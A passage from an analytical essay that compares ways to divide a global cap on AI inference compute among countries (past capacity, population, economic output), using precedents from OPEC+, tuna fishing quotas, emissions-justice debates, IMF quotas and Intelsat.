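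The closest published proposal to such a formula divides allowances among companies. In *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose an annual limit on the power that AI companies use for inference. They leave out training because they think limiting it would damage research. They would give the allowances away, since companies that had to buy them might move to countries without the scheme, a problem they call "AI leakage". A worldwide cap would mostly remove that reason for free allowances, because companies could avoid it only by moving to states outside the treaty.

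Their paper sets out grandfathering as A = γ × H, where H is a company's historical level and γ is a number between 0 and 1. (In the 80-unit example, γ is 0.8.) But they consider it weak at encouraging efficient technology and choose benchmarking instead:

A = O × B × C

Here O is the number of operations a company runs, B is a benchmark for the power each operation should need, and C is an assistance factor that the regulator can leave at 1. If C is 1 and three companies each run 100 operations, all three receive the same power allowance. The company that matches the benchmark has enough for its 100 operations. One that needs 20 percent less power per operation has enough for 125 and can sell the surplus. One that needs 25 percent more has enough for only 80 and has to buy the rest.

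Because O is the company's own use, a company that doubles its operations doubles its allowance. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten every year as efficiency improves. But a global inference cap requires a fixed total, and the total allowance would still rise whenever use grew faster than the benchmark fell.

They also prove that companies compute less under their scheme. In their model, each extra operation benefits a company less than the last, at a rate set by a parameter k. The company pays a per operation and can trade operations at price b. Its optimal use falls from (k/a)^(1/(k+1)) to (k/(a+b))^(1/(k+1)). With k = 1 and a = b = 0.01, it falls from 10 to about 7.1.

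The proof holds the company's allowance fixed, though, while under the paper's own allocation rule the allowance rises with use. Adding that rule to the model undoes much of the result. Each operation at the benchmark uses a permit worth b and earns a new one worth b, so the company goes back to 10. The efficient company, which earns 1.25 permits per operation, runs about 11.5, more than it would with no scheme. A delay, such as the two-year rolling average the paper cites from the European Union's carbon market, would weaken the effect because the new permits arrive later. Under a fixed world total, overall use could not rise, but each country would still have reason to use up its allowance to protect the next one.

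### Updated baselines in OPEC+

Members of OPEC+, the alliance of oil exporters that includes Russia, limit their output to support the oil price. The alliance is now trying to update the baselines for those limits. Iraq and the United Arab Emirates expanded their capacity and wanted higher quotas, while capacity in some African member countries declined, according to The New Arab's *OPEC+ adopts plan for 2027 baselines ahead of July output hike talks*.

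In November 2025 OPEC+ ministers approved a yearly assessment of how much each member could produce, measured as the average output it can reach within 90 days and sustain for a full year, allowing for maintenance. This avoids the problem of updating by use, since a country does not have to pump oil to prove that it could. It also encourages countries to build capacity, which the Saudi energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, presented as an advantage, saying, "The process rewards those who invest in their upstream," meaning exploration and drilling. Argus Media's *Opec+ agrees mechanism to set new production baselines* (2025) also reports an exception for Iran, whose baseline would be its average production from August to October 2026, a period that turned out to fall during a war.

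The American consulting firm DeGolyer and MacNaughton assessed the capacity of most OPEC+ members. It put Iraq's at 4.9 million barrels a day, which Iraq said was too low, according to *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* (Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler, 2026). Kazakhstan also objected to its figure. *OPEC+ facing tricky talks on 2027 output, capacity targets* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026), drawing on Bloomberg, puts the assessment at 5 million and Iraq's claim at 5.2 million, which would make the technical gap quite small. Iraq is making a larger political demand for a quota of 5.9 million, according to *Iraq seen to consider suspending Opec membership amid capacity clash* (Gulf Times, 2026).

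The alliance met on November 29, 2026 but could not settle the matter. It kept its current targets, published no quotas for 2027 and gave members until the end of March for more talks with the consultants. It plans to decide on new targets in June 2027, or at an earlier meeting if market conditions allow. On November 30, three people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that Iraq was considering suspending its membership or leaving. *Iraq Reaffirms OPEC Commitment* (Lee, 2026) reported on December 2 that Iraq's oil ministry denied this and called the dispute purely technical.

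Members that produce less than their quota also cause problems. Russia pumped 8.4 million barrels a day in October against a quota of almost 10 million, and several Gulf producers are far below capacity because of the war with Iran. Jorge Leon, an analyst at Rystad Energy, said that every such country "has a credible argument that the shortfall is temporary." A state whose data centers had lost power would make the same argument about its inference share.

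Angola left OPEC in 2024 after a clash over its quota. The Emirates, which had sought a higher quota for years, left both OPEC and the wider OPEC+ alliance on May 1, 2026. In September they pumped about 3.9 million barrels a day, 470,000 more than their last quota allowed, according to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026). A country might gain less by leaving an inference cap. The Emirates own their oil but buy their chips from foreign companies, and a treaty could require those companies to stop selling to countries that leave.

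### Whose history counts in the Indian Ocean

The Indian Ocean Tuna Commission is a closer match than OPEC+ to a cap meant to limit harm, because it has its own scientific committee and a falling total. In May 2026 it set interim limits on yellowfin tuna for 2027 and 2028, totaling 436,867 tonnes a year. That is about 11 percent below the current catch of 489,742 tonnes reported by Baird Maritime, but still about 15,000 tonnes above what the commission's scientists say the stock can sustain.

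| | Yellowfin limit per year (tonnes) | Share of the total (%) |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 73,078 | 16.7 |
| Maldives | 47,195 | 10.8 |
| Indonesia | 45,426 | 10.4 |
| Iran | 42,000 | 9.6 |
| Seychelles | 39,577 | 9.1 |
| Sri Lanka | 33,245 | 7.6 |
| India | 25,000 | 5.7 |
| Oman | 25,000 | 5.7 |

According to Moosa (2026), in *Maldives chairs tuna commission, watches EU walk away with larger quota*, the European Union has the largest limit because its French and Spanish fleets have fished there heavily for decades and the calculation rewards past catches. The round figures for India, Oman and Iran suggest that bargaining determined some of the limits. A fleet that exceeds its limit has the excess deducted from its later quotas, or 125 percent of the excess if it exceeds the limit two years in a row. The president of the European fleet's trade group welcomed the deal, saying it preserved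 the EU quota and left coastal states room to develop their fisheries.

Fishing limits based on past catch favor countries that started fishing early, some of which are small and not especially wealthy. The Maldives, with about half a million people, has nearly twice India's limit because Maldivians have long fished for tuna.

The members have still not agreed on which country a catch should count toward. When a Spanish-flagged ship catches tuna in the waters of the Seychelles, the catch could be recorded under Spain, as the flag state, or under the Seychelles, as the coastal state. In October 2024 the commission's allocation committee asked its chair for options, including transition periods that would balance the two claims, and the chair responded with IOTC's *Chair's Paper on Catch Attribution* (2025). Ownership complicates things further, because more Spanish-owned purse seine tuna vessels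 now sail under the flag of the Seychelles than under Spain's.

A data center in the Emirates owned by an American company raises the same question, because its chips could count toward either country's baseline. The tuna commission was at least able to agree on interim numbers before settling the principle, and an inference treaty could do the same.

### Is past use a claim?

The practical case for grandfathering is that it limits disruption and respects the expectations of companies that built data centers when no limit existed. A proportional cut takes the same fraction from each country. Bornstein and Bedi reject equal allowances for companies on similar grounds, because a firm with hundreds of millions of users would have to turn many of them away if it had the same allowance as a start-up. American data centers answer requests from much of the world, so a steep cut in the American share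 would also reduce service in Nairobi and Delhi.

The philosopher Luc Bovens made a principled case for counting past use in *A Lockean Defense of Grandfathering Emission Rights* (2011). John Locke held that people come to own unclaimed land by working it, provided they leave enough and as good for others. Bovens applied this to the atmosphere, arguing that countries that built industries while the air could still absorb their emissions gained some claim to keep emitting, and that they do not lose it as soon as that capacity runs short. He defended past use as one consideration in a just scheme, not as the sole basis for dividing the cap.

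Simon Caney, a political philosopher, rejected grandfathering in *Justice and the Distribution of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2009). He argued that high past emissions do not entitle a country to emit more than others in the future, and that the rule leaves the least to poor people who have emitted little and need energy to escape poverty. *Cascading biases against poorer countries* (2018), a comment in *Nature Climate Change* by Sivan Kartha and colleagues, criticizes studies that list grandfathering beside principles of fairness and treat the whole set as a neutral range. Including grandfathering shifts the results in favor of high emitters, as does any formula that starts from present emissions and moves away from them only gradually.

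A defender of basing shares on existing capacity can reply that the transition should be gradual, because sudden cuts hurt people who did nothing wrong. That supports a temporary rule but not a permanent one. Chips last only a few years, so the investments that justify these shares will soon have paid off or failed, and permanent shares would outlast them.

Locke's argument fits chips better than emissions in one respect. The atmosphere was there before anyone used it, but someone had to design, build and pay for every data center, and the shortage would come from the treaty itself. His proviso that enough and as good be left for others is harder to meet, because the United States spent several years restricting the sale of advanced chips to China and, for a time, to much of the world. The Lockean claim also belongs to the companies that paid for the chips, and it is not obvious why it should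 pass to the government of the country where the chips are located.

On balance, there is a fairly strong case for giving past capacity some weight in the early years of a cap, but a weak case for basing permanent shares on it, especially where governments prevented others from buying capacity.

### Who gains and who loses

Grandfathering is by far the most favorable of the four rules for the United States. It also governs any later expansion, so if negotiators raised the cap from 80 to 130 units, the United States would receive 36 of the 50 new ones. China would keep about 8 units of an 80-unit cap, but its present holding is uncertain, and the figure could be anywhere from 4 to 12. China would therefore have more to gain from disputing the measurement than from most changes to the formula.

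India and the Gulf states are both building fast, but after a cut to 80 units the Gulf would have about 60 times India's capacity per person. India's 0.8 units would need roughly 240 megawatts at the power consumption of Colossus, while developers have announced 5 gigawatts of very large projects there. The Gulf's 1.6 units would need about 480 megawatts, against 8.5 gigawatts of announced projects. Any tight cap would stop most of this construction, but grandfathering would also hold India at 1 percent of the world's capacity when it has 18 percent of the world's people. The Emirates' recent conduct in OPEC suggests that they would resist a quota that lags behind their investment.

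Sub-Saharan Africa would have 0.08 units, or about 16,000 H100-equivalents for 48 states. The region has so little now that it would lose very little in absolute terms, but it could build no more unless another country gave up part of its share. Even the American ceilings of 2025 would have let it import about 10 units.

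## What if national shares follow population?

Grandfathering starts from chips, so a region with almost none gets almost nothing. A population rule ignores chips and counts people:

share = cap × (the country's population ÷ the world's population)

If 20 million H100-equivalents were shared equally among about 8.1 billion people, each country would get roughly one for every 400 residents. The table applies the rule to a cap of 100 units.

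| | Capacity now (units) | Share by population (units) | Change (units) | Share as a multiple of present capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 4.2 | −67.8 | 0.06 |
| China | 10 | 17 | +7 | 1.7 |
| European Union | 4 | 5.5 | +1.5 | 1.4 |
| India | 1 | 18 | +17 | 18 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | 0.6 | −1.4 | 0.3 |
| Brazil | 0.5 | 2.6 | +2.1 | 5.2 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 15 | +14.9 | 150 |
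| Rest of the world | 10.4 | 37 | +26.6 | 3.6 |

The United States would lose 67.8 of its 72 units, a 94 percent cut, and keep about 840,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI roughly estimates that Colossus 2, xAI's newer site in Memphis, will hold about 1.4 million when complete, so that one site would exceed the whole American share.

India's share would be 18 times its present capacity, and sub-Saharan Africa's would be 150 times. Both multiples depend on assumed figures for present capacity. If sub-Saharan Africa had 0.3 units instead of 0.1, its multiple would fall to 50, though its share would still be 15 units.

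Small states that host data centers for foreign customers would also lose. The Emirates, with 10.8 million people, would get about 0.13 units, or 27,000 H100-equivalents. By another of Epoch AI's rough estimates, the campus that American and Emirati companies plan in Abu Dhabi could reach 20 million H100-equivalents by 2030, as many as the whole world had in May 2026. Malaysia would get about 0.43 units, which would draw about 130 megawatts at Colossus's rate of power consumption, but it was on course to have 3.5 gigawatts of data centers in 2027.

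China would gain, since it has 17 percent of the world's population and even the highest estimate of its present holding is 15 percent. Its smuggled chips would not affect its share, although inspectors would still have to count them to check that China kept to its limit.

### The argument from the atmosphere

The case for equal shares per person comes mainly from a dispute about natural sinks, the oceans, forests and soils that absorb greenhouse gases. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, a research group in Washington, ranked Brazil, China and India among the top five contributors to global warming. Its index credited sinks to countries in proportion to their emissions, which amounted to grandfathering.

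In *Global warming in an unequal world*, the Indian environmentalists Agarwal and Narain (1991) called the attempt to make developing countries share the blame for global warming "environmental colonialism". They argued that the sinks that absorb emissions are a common heritage, and that a country does harm only when it emits more than its share of what the earth can absorb. Their institute, the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, therefore divided the sinks among countries by population. According to Green Left's *Greenhouse*, India had 16 percent of the world's people and so received 16 percent of the sinks, but its carbon dioxide emissions equaled only 6 percent of the sinks' capacity. By this calculation, India could double its emissions and stay within its allowance. Agarwal and Narain also proposed a worldwide system of tradable permits.

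Critics answered that a country's population has nothing to do with sinks. India Environment Portal's commentary *Debate renewed on blame for global warming* called this the basic flaw in the argument, but found some justice in the political case about who should carry the burden. The objection is weak because geography offers no better way to divide the oceans, which are among the largest sinks and belong to no country.

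Equal shares soon became a negotiating position. The Global Commons Institute, a campaign group in London, told negotiators they had to choose between unequal rights based on income and equal rights per person. It objected to economists measuring climate damage in dollars, because that method counts the same harm as smaller in a poor country. The group later promoted gradual convergence to equal shares.

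Legal scholars also took up the argument. Saltzman's *Distributing emissions rights in the global order* based equal shares on a principle of equal treatment. Sinden (2010) wrote that anyone who seriously considers how to divide the atmosphere justly reaches the "unremarkable conclusion" that each person should have the same amount. The political philosopher Steve Vanderheiden observed in 2011 that most scholars in the debate defended some version of equal emission rights.

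### Does the premise hold for chips?

The argument for dividing the atmosphere equally is that nobody made its capacity to absorb carbon dioxide, so nobody has a prior claim to it, which makes equal division the natural starting point. But people do make chips. At the hardware price of Colossus, the 72 units now in the United States cost about $500 billion, and companies paid for them without help from most of the people who would share in them.

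Defenders of equal shares can reply that the treaty leaves the chips with their owners and divides only the amount of inference the cap allows, which nobody built. Similarly, companies built and paid for coal plants, but few people think this gave them a claim to part of the atmosphere. The Mary Robinson Foundation's *The Many Faces of Climate Justice* (2015) argues for sharing a fixed emissions budget because any unit one person emits becomes unavailable to everyone else. The same would be true of inference under a cap.

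This reply has some force, but it depends on why governments set the cap. Sinks exist without a treaty, while negotiators would choose the size of an inference cap. If they chose it because total use above some level endangered everyone, the room below that level would resemble a sink, and a person in Lagos would have as good a claim to it as one in Seattle. If the cap came from a bargain between the United States and China over their own rivalry, it would be hard to call the result a common heritage. Other countries could still demand a share as a condition of joining, but that would be a different claim from one based on common heritage.

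The companies have also spent money on their chips. A chip is worth much less if its owner may not use it for serving, though the owner could use it for training or sell it to a country with spare units. That loss seems to justify compensation or a period of notice, but not a permanent share.

Philosophers who want more equality raise a different objection. They ask why anyone should equalize one good while leaving income, land and oil unequally distributed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Climate Justice*, by Simon Caney, calls it "misguided and quixotic" to apply principles of justice to climate change in isolation. An equal split of inference has the same defect. It gives each person in Saudi Arabia and Chad the same amount, although the Saudi government could easily pay for other ways to provide the same services. Miller (2008), another critic of equal emissions per person,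 looks for principles that specify what each group must do to keep the total below the dangerous level. The population formula at least meets that requirement, since every government could easily calculate its share.

Shares based on population would also go to governments rather than to individuals. In a typical cap-and-trade scheme, as *Close Examination of the Principle of Global Per-Capita Allocation* (2013) describes it, countries receive the permits and then give or sell them to firms. A farmer in Bihar would never hold her four-hundredth of an H100. Her government could sell it to a call center in Mumbai or keep it for the army, and the formula would not prevent either.

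In the best-known critique, *Should Greenhouse Gas Permits Be Allocated on a Per Capita Basis?*, Posner and Sunstein (2009) accept the appeal of giving each person the same entitlement regardless of birthplace. They compare this approach with allocation by existing emissions and with openly redistributive schemes. They conclude that equal shares do poorly at balancing welfare and fairness against what governments will accept, and that insisting on them could prevent a treaty. The political problem would be worse for an inference cap, because the United States now holds almost three-quarters of AI capacity, whereas it produced roughly a fifth of the world's carbon dioxide when they wrote.

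### Which people, and in which year

Population data are far better than chip data, and the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* allows a comparison over six decades. The table below shows the national shares each estimate would give under a 100-unit cap.

| | 1995 population (units) | 2024 population (units) | Projected 2054 population (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
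| China | 21.2 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| European Union | 7.4 | 5.5 | 4.2 |
| India | 16.6 | 17.8 | 17.3 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Brazil | 2.8 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 9.9 | 15.1 | 22.5 |
| Rest of the world | 37.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 |

The choice of population year hardly matters for the United States, whose share changes by less than one unit in 59 years. With grandfathering, moving the baseline by two years could change that share by several units. The population year matters more for China, which would lose five units if the treaty used projections for 2054, and for sub-Saharan Africa, which would gain more than seven.

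Population projections are a doubtful basis for a treaty. Within a decade, the United Nations lowered its forecast of world population in 2100 by about 700 million. There is also little reason to base permits for the 2020s on people who will be born in the 2040s.

Critics of Agarwal and Narain noticed early that quotas based on population would keep growing in developing countries. Basing shares on a fixed year's population would prevent this. It would also remove any incentive to raise birth rates, though that incentive would be small, since at the price of Colossus one more baby would bring a country a share of computing hardware worth less than $100. Freezing shares would be a larger problem for fast-growing places. If governments had frozen them at 1995 populations, sub-Saharan Africa would now have a third less than its current population would justify.

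If the treaty freezes population counts at one year, a nurse who later moves from Nigeria to Canada still counts toward Nigeria's share. The United Nations expects immigration to be the main source of population growth through 2054 in 52 countries and areas, including the United States, Canada and Australia, so these countries would prefer regular updates. The Emirates grew from 2.4 million people in 1995 to 10.8 million in 2024, mostly through foreign workers, whom United Nations figures count as residents. Counting citizens instead would cut the Emirates' already tiny share by about nine-tenths and shift most of the difference to South Asia.

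Some early proposals for emission permits counted only adults, again to avoid rewarding high birth rates. About half the people of sub-Saharan Africa are under 18, so this rule would reduce the region's share from 15 units to roughly 11 and raise China's to nearly 20. The argument for leaving children out is weaker for inference than for emissions, because children don't drive cars but do use chatbots for schoolwork. Regions with many pupils and few teachers may benefit most from that use.

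Dividing the cap by population requires reliable population counts, which some countries lack. The United Nations had counts from 2019 or later for 114 countries and areas, which contain 54 percent of the world's people. For 23 others, including Nigeria, the latest census dated from before 2009. Nigeria's was from 2006. Its share would be about 2.8 units, so an overcount of 5 percent would give it an extra 0.14 units, more than all of sub-Saharan Africa has today. Negotiators would do better to use United Nations estimates than national figures, and to update them every five years or so. Shares change little over such a short period. JIRCAS, a Japanese agricultural research center, gives India 1.48 billion people and the United States 350 million in 2026, which leaves their shares almost the same as in 2024.

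### When a country cannot use its share

If the cap took effect tomorrow and no permits were traded, the United States could run only its 4.2 units and the Gulf its 0.6. Everyone else in the table has fewer chips than permits and could run only what they have, about 26 units in all. At most 31 of the 100 units would be in use, a limit governments could set directly if they wanted it. American companies would switch off hardware that cost about $475 billion at Colossus prices.

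For some countries the gap might close within several years. At Colossus's power consumption, India's announced giant projects would run about 17 units, nearly its whole share. Reliance Industries' planned one-gigawatt site at Jamnagar in Gujarat would account for about 5.5 of those, by Epoch AI's estimate. Brazil's announced projects would come to three times its share. Europe 2031 lists no such projects in sub-Saharan Africa, which has a share of 15 units.

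A country can be entitled to far more inference than it is able to run, as the Democratic Republic of the Congo shows. Its 2024 population of 107.5 million would entitle it to 1.3 units, or about 265,000 H100-equivalents. Running these around the clock would take about 400 megawatts at Colossus's rate of power use, or about 180 megawatts at the average implied by The Decoder's figures (10 gigawatts for 15 million H100-equivalents).

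The Democratic Republic of Congo has roughly 3 gigawatts of generating capacity, mostly from dams on the Congo River. Only about a fifth of its people have electricity, and its copper and cobalt mines already need more power than the grid can deliver. Its commercial data centers probably draw no more than a few megawatts in total. Just the chips needed to use its population-based share would cost about $9 billion, more than a tenth of the country's annual GDP. Even if the government could raise the money, it would have good reasons to spend it on power lines first.

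More dams alone would not solve the problem, because neither dams nor a permit would remove the obstacles of regulation, finance and trust that Lokshin describes.

Counting inference by the user's country would remove part of the difficulty, because the Congo would then need phones and internet connections instead of 400 megawatts. The American cut would also be smaller than 67.8 units, because inference run on American chips for foreign users would count against those users' countries. Poverty would still limit use. A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year, about a third of average income per person in the Congo, and someone has to pay for the chips that run the free versions too.

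None of this refutes the claim to an equal share. A country that cannot use its units this year may be able to in ten years, and under grandfathering it would have none to use then. The objection is to leaving the units idle in the meantime. A treaty could let unused units lapse and pass to countries with spare chips, but then most of sub-Saharan Africa's share would go back to the incumbents, and the Congo would get nothing for its units. If the Congo could instead lease them out year by year, the chips would keep running and the Congo would keep its claim.

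## What if national shares follow economic output?

Filling a population-based share with chips would cost the Democratic Republic of the Congo more than a tenth of its yearly GDP. If shares followed market GDP instead, filling them would cost every country the same fraction of its income. The rule is

share = cap × (the country's GDP ÷ the world's GDP)

World output is about $117 trillion a year at market exchange rates. With a cap of 100 units, a country would get roughly one H100-equivalent for every $6 million of annual output. The table applies the rule using both market GDP and PPP GDP, which adjusts for local prices.

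| | Capacity now (units) | Share by market GDP (units) | Share by PPP GDP (units) | Share by population (units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 26 | 15 | 4.2 |
| China | 10 | 17 | 20 | 17 |
| European Union | 4 | 18 | 14 | 5.5 |
| India | 1 | 3.5 | 8.5 | 18 |
| Gulf (UAE and Saudi Arabia) | 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.6 |
| Brazil | 0.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 15 |
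| Rest of the world | 10.4 | 30 | 35 | 37 |

The United States would lose 46 units under market GDP and 57 under PPP GDP. Because the European Union has a large economy and few chips, it would gain 14 under market GDP, twice as much as China. The Gulf states would lose a little under either measure.

Without permit trading, countries would use about 54 units under market GDP and 43 under PPP GDP, compared with 31 under the population rule.

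### Market prices or local prices

Switching from market to PPP GDP gives India 5 more units, China 3 and sub-Saharan Africa 1.6, which nearly doubles that region's share. The United States loses 11 units and the European Union 4.

The choice between market GDP and PPP GDP matters more to India than a decade of fast growth. If India grew by 6 percent a year and the world by 3, India's share by market GDP would rise from 3.5 units to about 4.7 in ten years, whereas using PPP would give it 8.5 units immediately.

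Market GDP better reflects what a country can afford, because chips have a single world price, while PPP GDP better reflects how much work people do and so how much of it AI could help with. Market GDP also changes with the exchange rate. Ethiopia floated the birr in July 2024, and within months the currency had lost about half its value against the dollar. Ethiopia's share of world output at market rates fell sharply, although its farms and factories were producing about as much as before.

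PPP figures can shift abruptly because they rely on price surveys that governments carry out only every few years. In 2007 a new round of surveys cut China's estimated share of world output from roughly 14 percent to 10. Market GDP can change just as suddenly. Nigeria's recorded GDP rose 89 percent in 2014, when its statistics office updated an old base year. Ireland's rose by about a quarter in 2015, largely because multinational companies moved assets there on paper. An AI company could therefore raise Ireland's share of the cap by booking profits there, even if it ran no chips in the country.

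### Does output measure productive use?

The main argument for an output rule is that an economy with more offices, hospitals and factories has more work for AI to do. Output would then be a rough forecast of demand, and a treaty that followed it would leave fewer permits idle. The rule would also keep costs manageable. At the hardware price of Colossus, 100 units cost about $700 billion, or 0.6 percent of world output, and if shares followed market GDP, each country would pay 0.6 percent of its own output to fill its share. The Congo's share would be about 0.07 units and need roughly 20 megawatts instead of 400. If shares followed PPP GDP, India would spend about 1.5 percent of a year's market GDP to fill its share, and sub-Saharan Africa about 1.1 percent.

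GDP measures what customers pay, which is a poor guide to how much good a service does. A bookkeeper in Nairobi may close as many accounts in a week as one in Chicago for a tenth of the fee. Shares based on market GDP would then give Kenya a tenth as much inference for the same work. Adjusting GDP for purchasing power would correct part of that gap, but neither measure counts most unpaid work at home.

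The rule also gives the poorest people the least inference. Sub-Saharan Africa has 15 percent of the world's people and would get 1.8 units under market GDP. An American would have about 50 times as much inference as a person in the region, or 16 times under PPP GDP. Today the ratio is about 2,600, so even market GDP would narrow the gap greatly. The remaining gap is hard to defend on grounds of productive use, because a clinic's first few hundred requests a day probably matter more than an advertising agency's last few hundred. Output is a reasonable predictor of where paying demand will be, but that doesn't mean this demand should be met first.

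### When AI itself raises output

If AI makes an economy more productive, a country with a larger share of inference will produce more and receive a larger share at the next revision. The size of this effect depends on α, the percentage by which output rises when a country gets 1 percent more inference. Suppose two countries have equal populations, but one would produce 10 percent more than the other if both had the same amount of inference.

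Under the population rule, the lead stays at 10 percent. Under the output rule, the leading country gets 10 percent more inference, which raises its output again, which raises its share again. Each round adds less than the last as long as α is below 1. If R is the final ratio of the two outputs, then R = 1.1 × R^α, which gives

R = 1.1^(1/(1−α))

With α at 0.05, the lead grows only from 10 percent to 10.6 percent. With α at 0.3, it settles near 15 percent. With α at 0.9, which would mean AI did most of the work in the economy, the leading country would eventually produce about 2.6 times as much as the other. The circular effect is therefore a minor flaw while AI is one tool among many, but it could become the rule's worst feature if AI replaced most labor.

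Some of the benefit would go to other countries. If chips in Virginia process an Indian insurer's requests, the cloud company's revenue adds to American output, but the insurer's higher productivity adds to India's. The feedback is weaker when a country's output depends less on the chips it hosts.

### Revising shares as economies grow

Suppose a treaty initially divides 100 units of inference between two economies in proportion to their output. Economy A produces 800 and grows by 2 percent a year, while economy B produces 200 and grows by 6 percent.

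| | Output of A | Output of B | B's units if shares are fixed | B's units if revised every five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 800 | 200 | 20 | 20 |
| After 5 years | 883 | 268 | 20 | 23.3 |
| After 10 years | 975 | 358 | 20 | 26.9 |

If shares stay fixed, B has 32 percent less inference per unit of output than A after ten years. If negotiators revise them every five years, B gets 3.3 more units a year for the second half of the decade and another 3.6 a year after that. Over the ten years, B gets 200 units with fixed shares, 216 with revision every five years and about 230 with yearly revision. Because five-year revision lags behind growth, it gives B only a little more than half of the extra units that yearly revision would.

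A's economy grows by 22 percent over the decade, yet its share falls by 6.9 units. Governments could avoid that cut by raising the cap to 104.2 units at the first revision and 109.4 at the second. A would then keep its 80 units throughout, and B would receive all the new ones. Under a fixed cap, A has to give up units, which is far harder to agree on.

### The IMF's quota formula

The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial difficulty, has the best-known formula that bases national shares largely on output. Each member has a quota, which sets how much money it must pay in and most of its voting power, and guides how much it may borrow. The current formula dates from 2008:

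calculated share = (0.5 × GDP + 0.3 × openness + 0.15 × variability + 0.05 × reserves)^0.95

The weights appear in *How member countries' quotas are determined* (2012), a copy of the IMF's explanation. Each variable is a country's percentage of the world total. GDP is a three-year average that blends market GDP (60 percent) with PPP GDP (40 percent), according to the IMF. Applying only that blend to the common table would give the United States 21.6 units, China 18.2, India 5.5 and sub-Saharan Africa 2.4. Openness is the sum of a country's payments to and receipts from the rest of the world. Variability measures how much a country's receipts and capital flows vary from year to year, as a sign of how likely it is to need a loan.

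The exponent of 0.95 compresses the results, so that large members lose a little and small ones gain. After applying it, the IMF rescales the shares to add up to 100 percent. Imagine a fund with two members, where the smaller one has 10 percent of market GDP, 20 percent of PPP GDP, 10 percent of openness, 20 percent of variability and 40 percent of reserves:

- Its blended GDP is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 20 = 14 percent.
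- The weighted sum is 7 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 15 percent, which leaves 85 percent for the larger member.
- Compression turns 0.15 into 0.165 and 0.85 into 0.857, which add up to 1.022.
- Rescaling gives the smaller member 0.165 ÷ 1.022, or 16.1 percent.

The effect is larger for tiny economies. The exponent raises the share of a member whose weighted sum is 0.1 percent by about 30 percent relative to the share of a member at 20 percent. IMF staff have also simulated exponents of 0.925 and 0.975.

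### Why actual quotas differ from the formula

The IMF's formula guides negotiations, but members decide the quotas. They usually apply the formula only to newly created quotas, so old shares persist. In *A Challenging Imperative*, Colodenco, Asef Horno and Zucker-Marques (2025) calculated what would happen if the IMF applied the formula strictly to every quota. The American share of votes would fall from 16.5 percent to 13.99, and China's would rise from 6.08 to 13.84.

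A change in IMF quotas needs 85 percent of the votes, so any member with more than 15 percent can block it alone. Only the United States has that many, and it would lose its veto if the IMF's formula were strictly applied. European countries can also block a change if they vote together. Colodenco and colleagues therefore looked only for reforms that would preserve both vetoes and keep China from gaining one. Their main proposal gives GDP a weight of 85 percent, drops openness and reserves, and lowers the exponent that compresses shares to 0.903, which would more than double the advantage that compression gives the smallest members.

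They also found that sub-Saharan Africa would lose votes under strict use of the present formula. An output-based split of inference would instead raise the region from 0.1 units to between 1.8 and 3.4, because its current share of inference is far below its share of output. China's position at the IMF also makes it harder to build a coalition for change. Reza Baqir, a former governor of Pakistan's central bank, told GlobalCapital for *West keeping grip on IMF risks global 'fragmentation'* that other emerging economies have less reason to campaign together when one of them would gain so much more than the rest. An output-based inference cap would spread the gains more widely.

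The World Bank has also had trouble matching votes to economic weight. Its members have promised to do so since its founding, yet China, India and Indonesia remain clearly underrepresented (Vestergaard and Wade, 2025, *How Western states keep the lead in the World Bank*).

### Where the latest quota review stands

IMF members last agreed to shift quota shares in 2010, and the change took effect in 2016. *Understanding the debate over IMF quota reform* (Tran, 2024) explains that the next increase, which members approved in December 2023 at the end of the 16th review, raised every quota by 50 percent. This grandfathered the existing shares by dividing the increase in proportion to them. Janet Yellen, then US Treasury Secretary, backed the proportional increase, and Washington made any shift in shares conditional on China's conduct within the IMF, according to the Bretton Woods Project (2023),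 a campaign group that monitors the Fund.

Even the proportional increase has stalled. It needs the consent of members with 85 percent of the votes, so it cannot take effect without the United States, which had not ratified it as of April 2026 (Bretton Woods Project, 2026). The original deadline for consent was in November 2024. The IMF's board has extended it several times, most recently to November 15, 2026 (Yaregal, 2026). Ethiopia has about 1.6 percent of the world's people but 0.06 percent of the quotas.

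The 17th review, due in 2028, is supposed to deal with the shares themselves. Members first promised options for a realignment by June 2025, possibly including a new formula. They then postponed the work to spring 2026 and reduced it to "a set of principles", as the Bretton Woods Project (2025) noted. Under the principles the IMF (2026) published in April, formulas should continue to guide quota shares, the poorest members should keep theirs, and no review should bring "excessive change" to any member's share. Members have agreed to develop a new formula. In September the finance ministers of the BRICS group, which includes China, India and Brazil, again cited emerging economies' growing share of world output as grounds for reform, according to Reuters' *BRICS finance chiefs urge reform of global development financial institutions* (2026). By October the IMF was exploring a formula that could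 raise Ethiopia's share, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia May Gain Voice in IMF Quota Reform* (2026).

The IMF's formula has calculated a share for every member for years, and most of the delay in revising actual shares comes from the voting rule. A treaty on inference could avoid some of this delay by having new shares take effect on a fixed date unless a large majority voted to stop them. Countries whose shares fell would then need allies to block a revision, whereas at the IMF the United States can block one alone. The United States would presumably bargain hard over that clause before signing.

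### Intelsat and shares based on use

Governments set up Intelsat in 1964 to run a global communications satellite network. Under permanent agreements that took effect in 1973, each member's investment share equaled its share of satellite use, measured by the charges it paid and recalculated regularly, with a minimum of 0.05 percent. Members with larger shares paid more of the cost of new satellites, received more of the revenue and cast more votes, up to 40 percent of the total. Comsat, the company that represented the United States, began with 61 percent and had about a quarter by the 1980s, as telephone traffic grew elsewhere.

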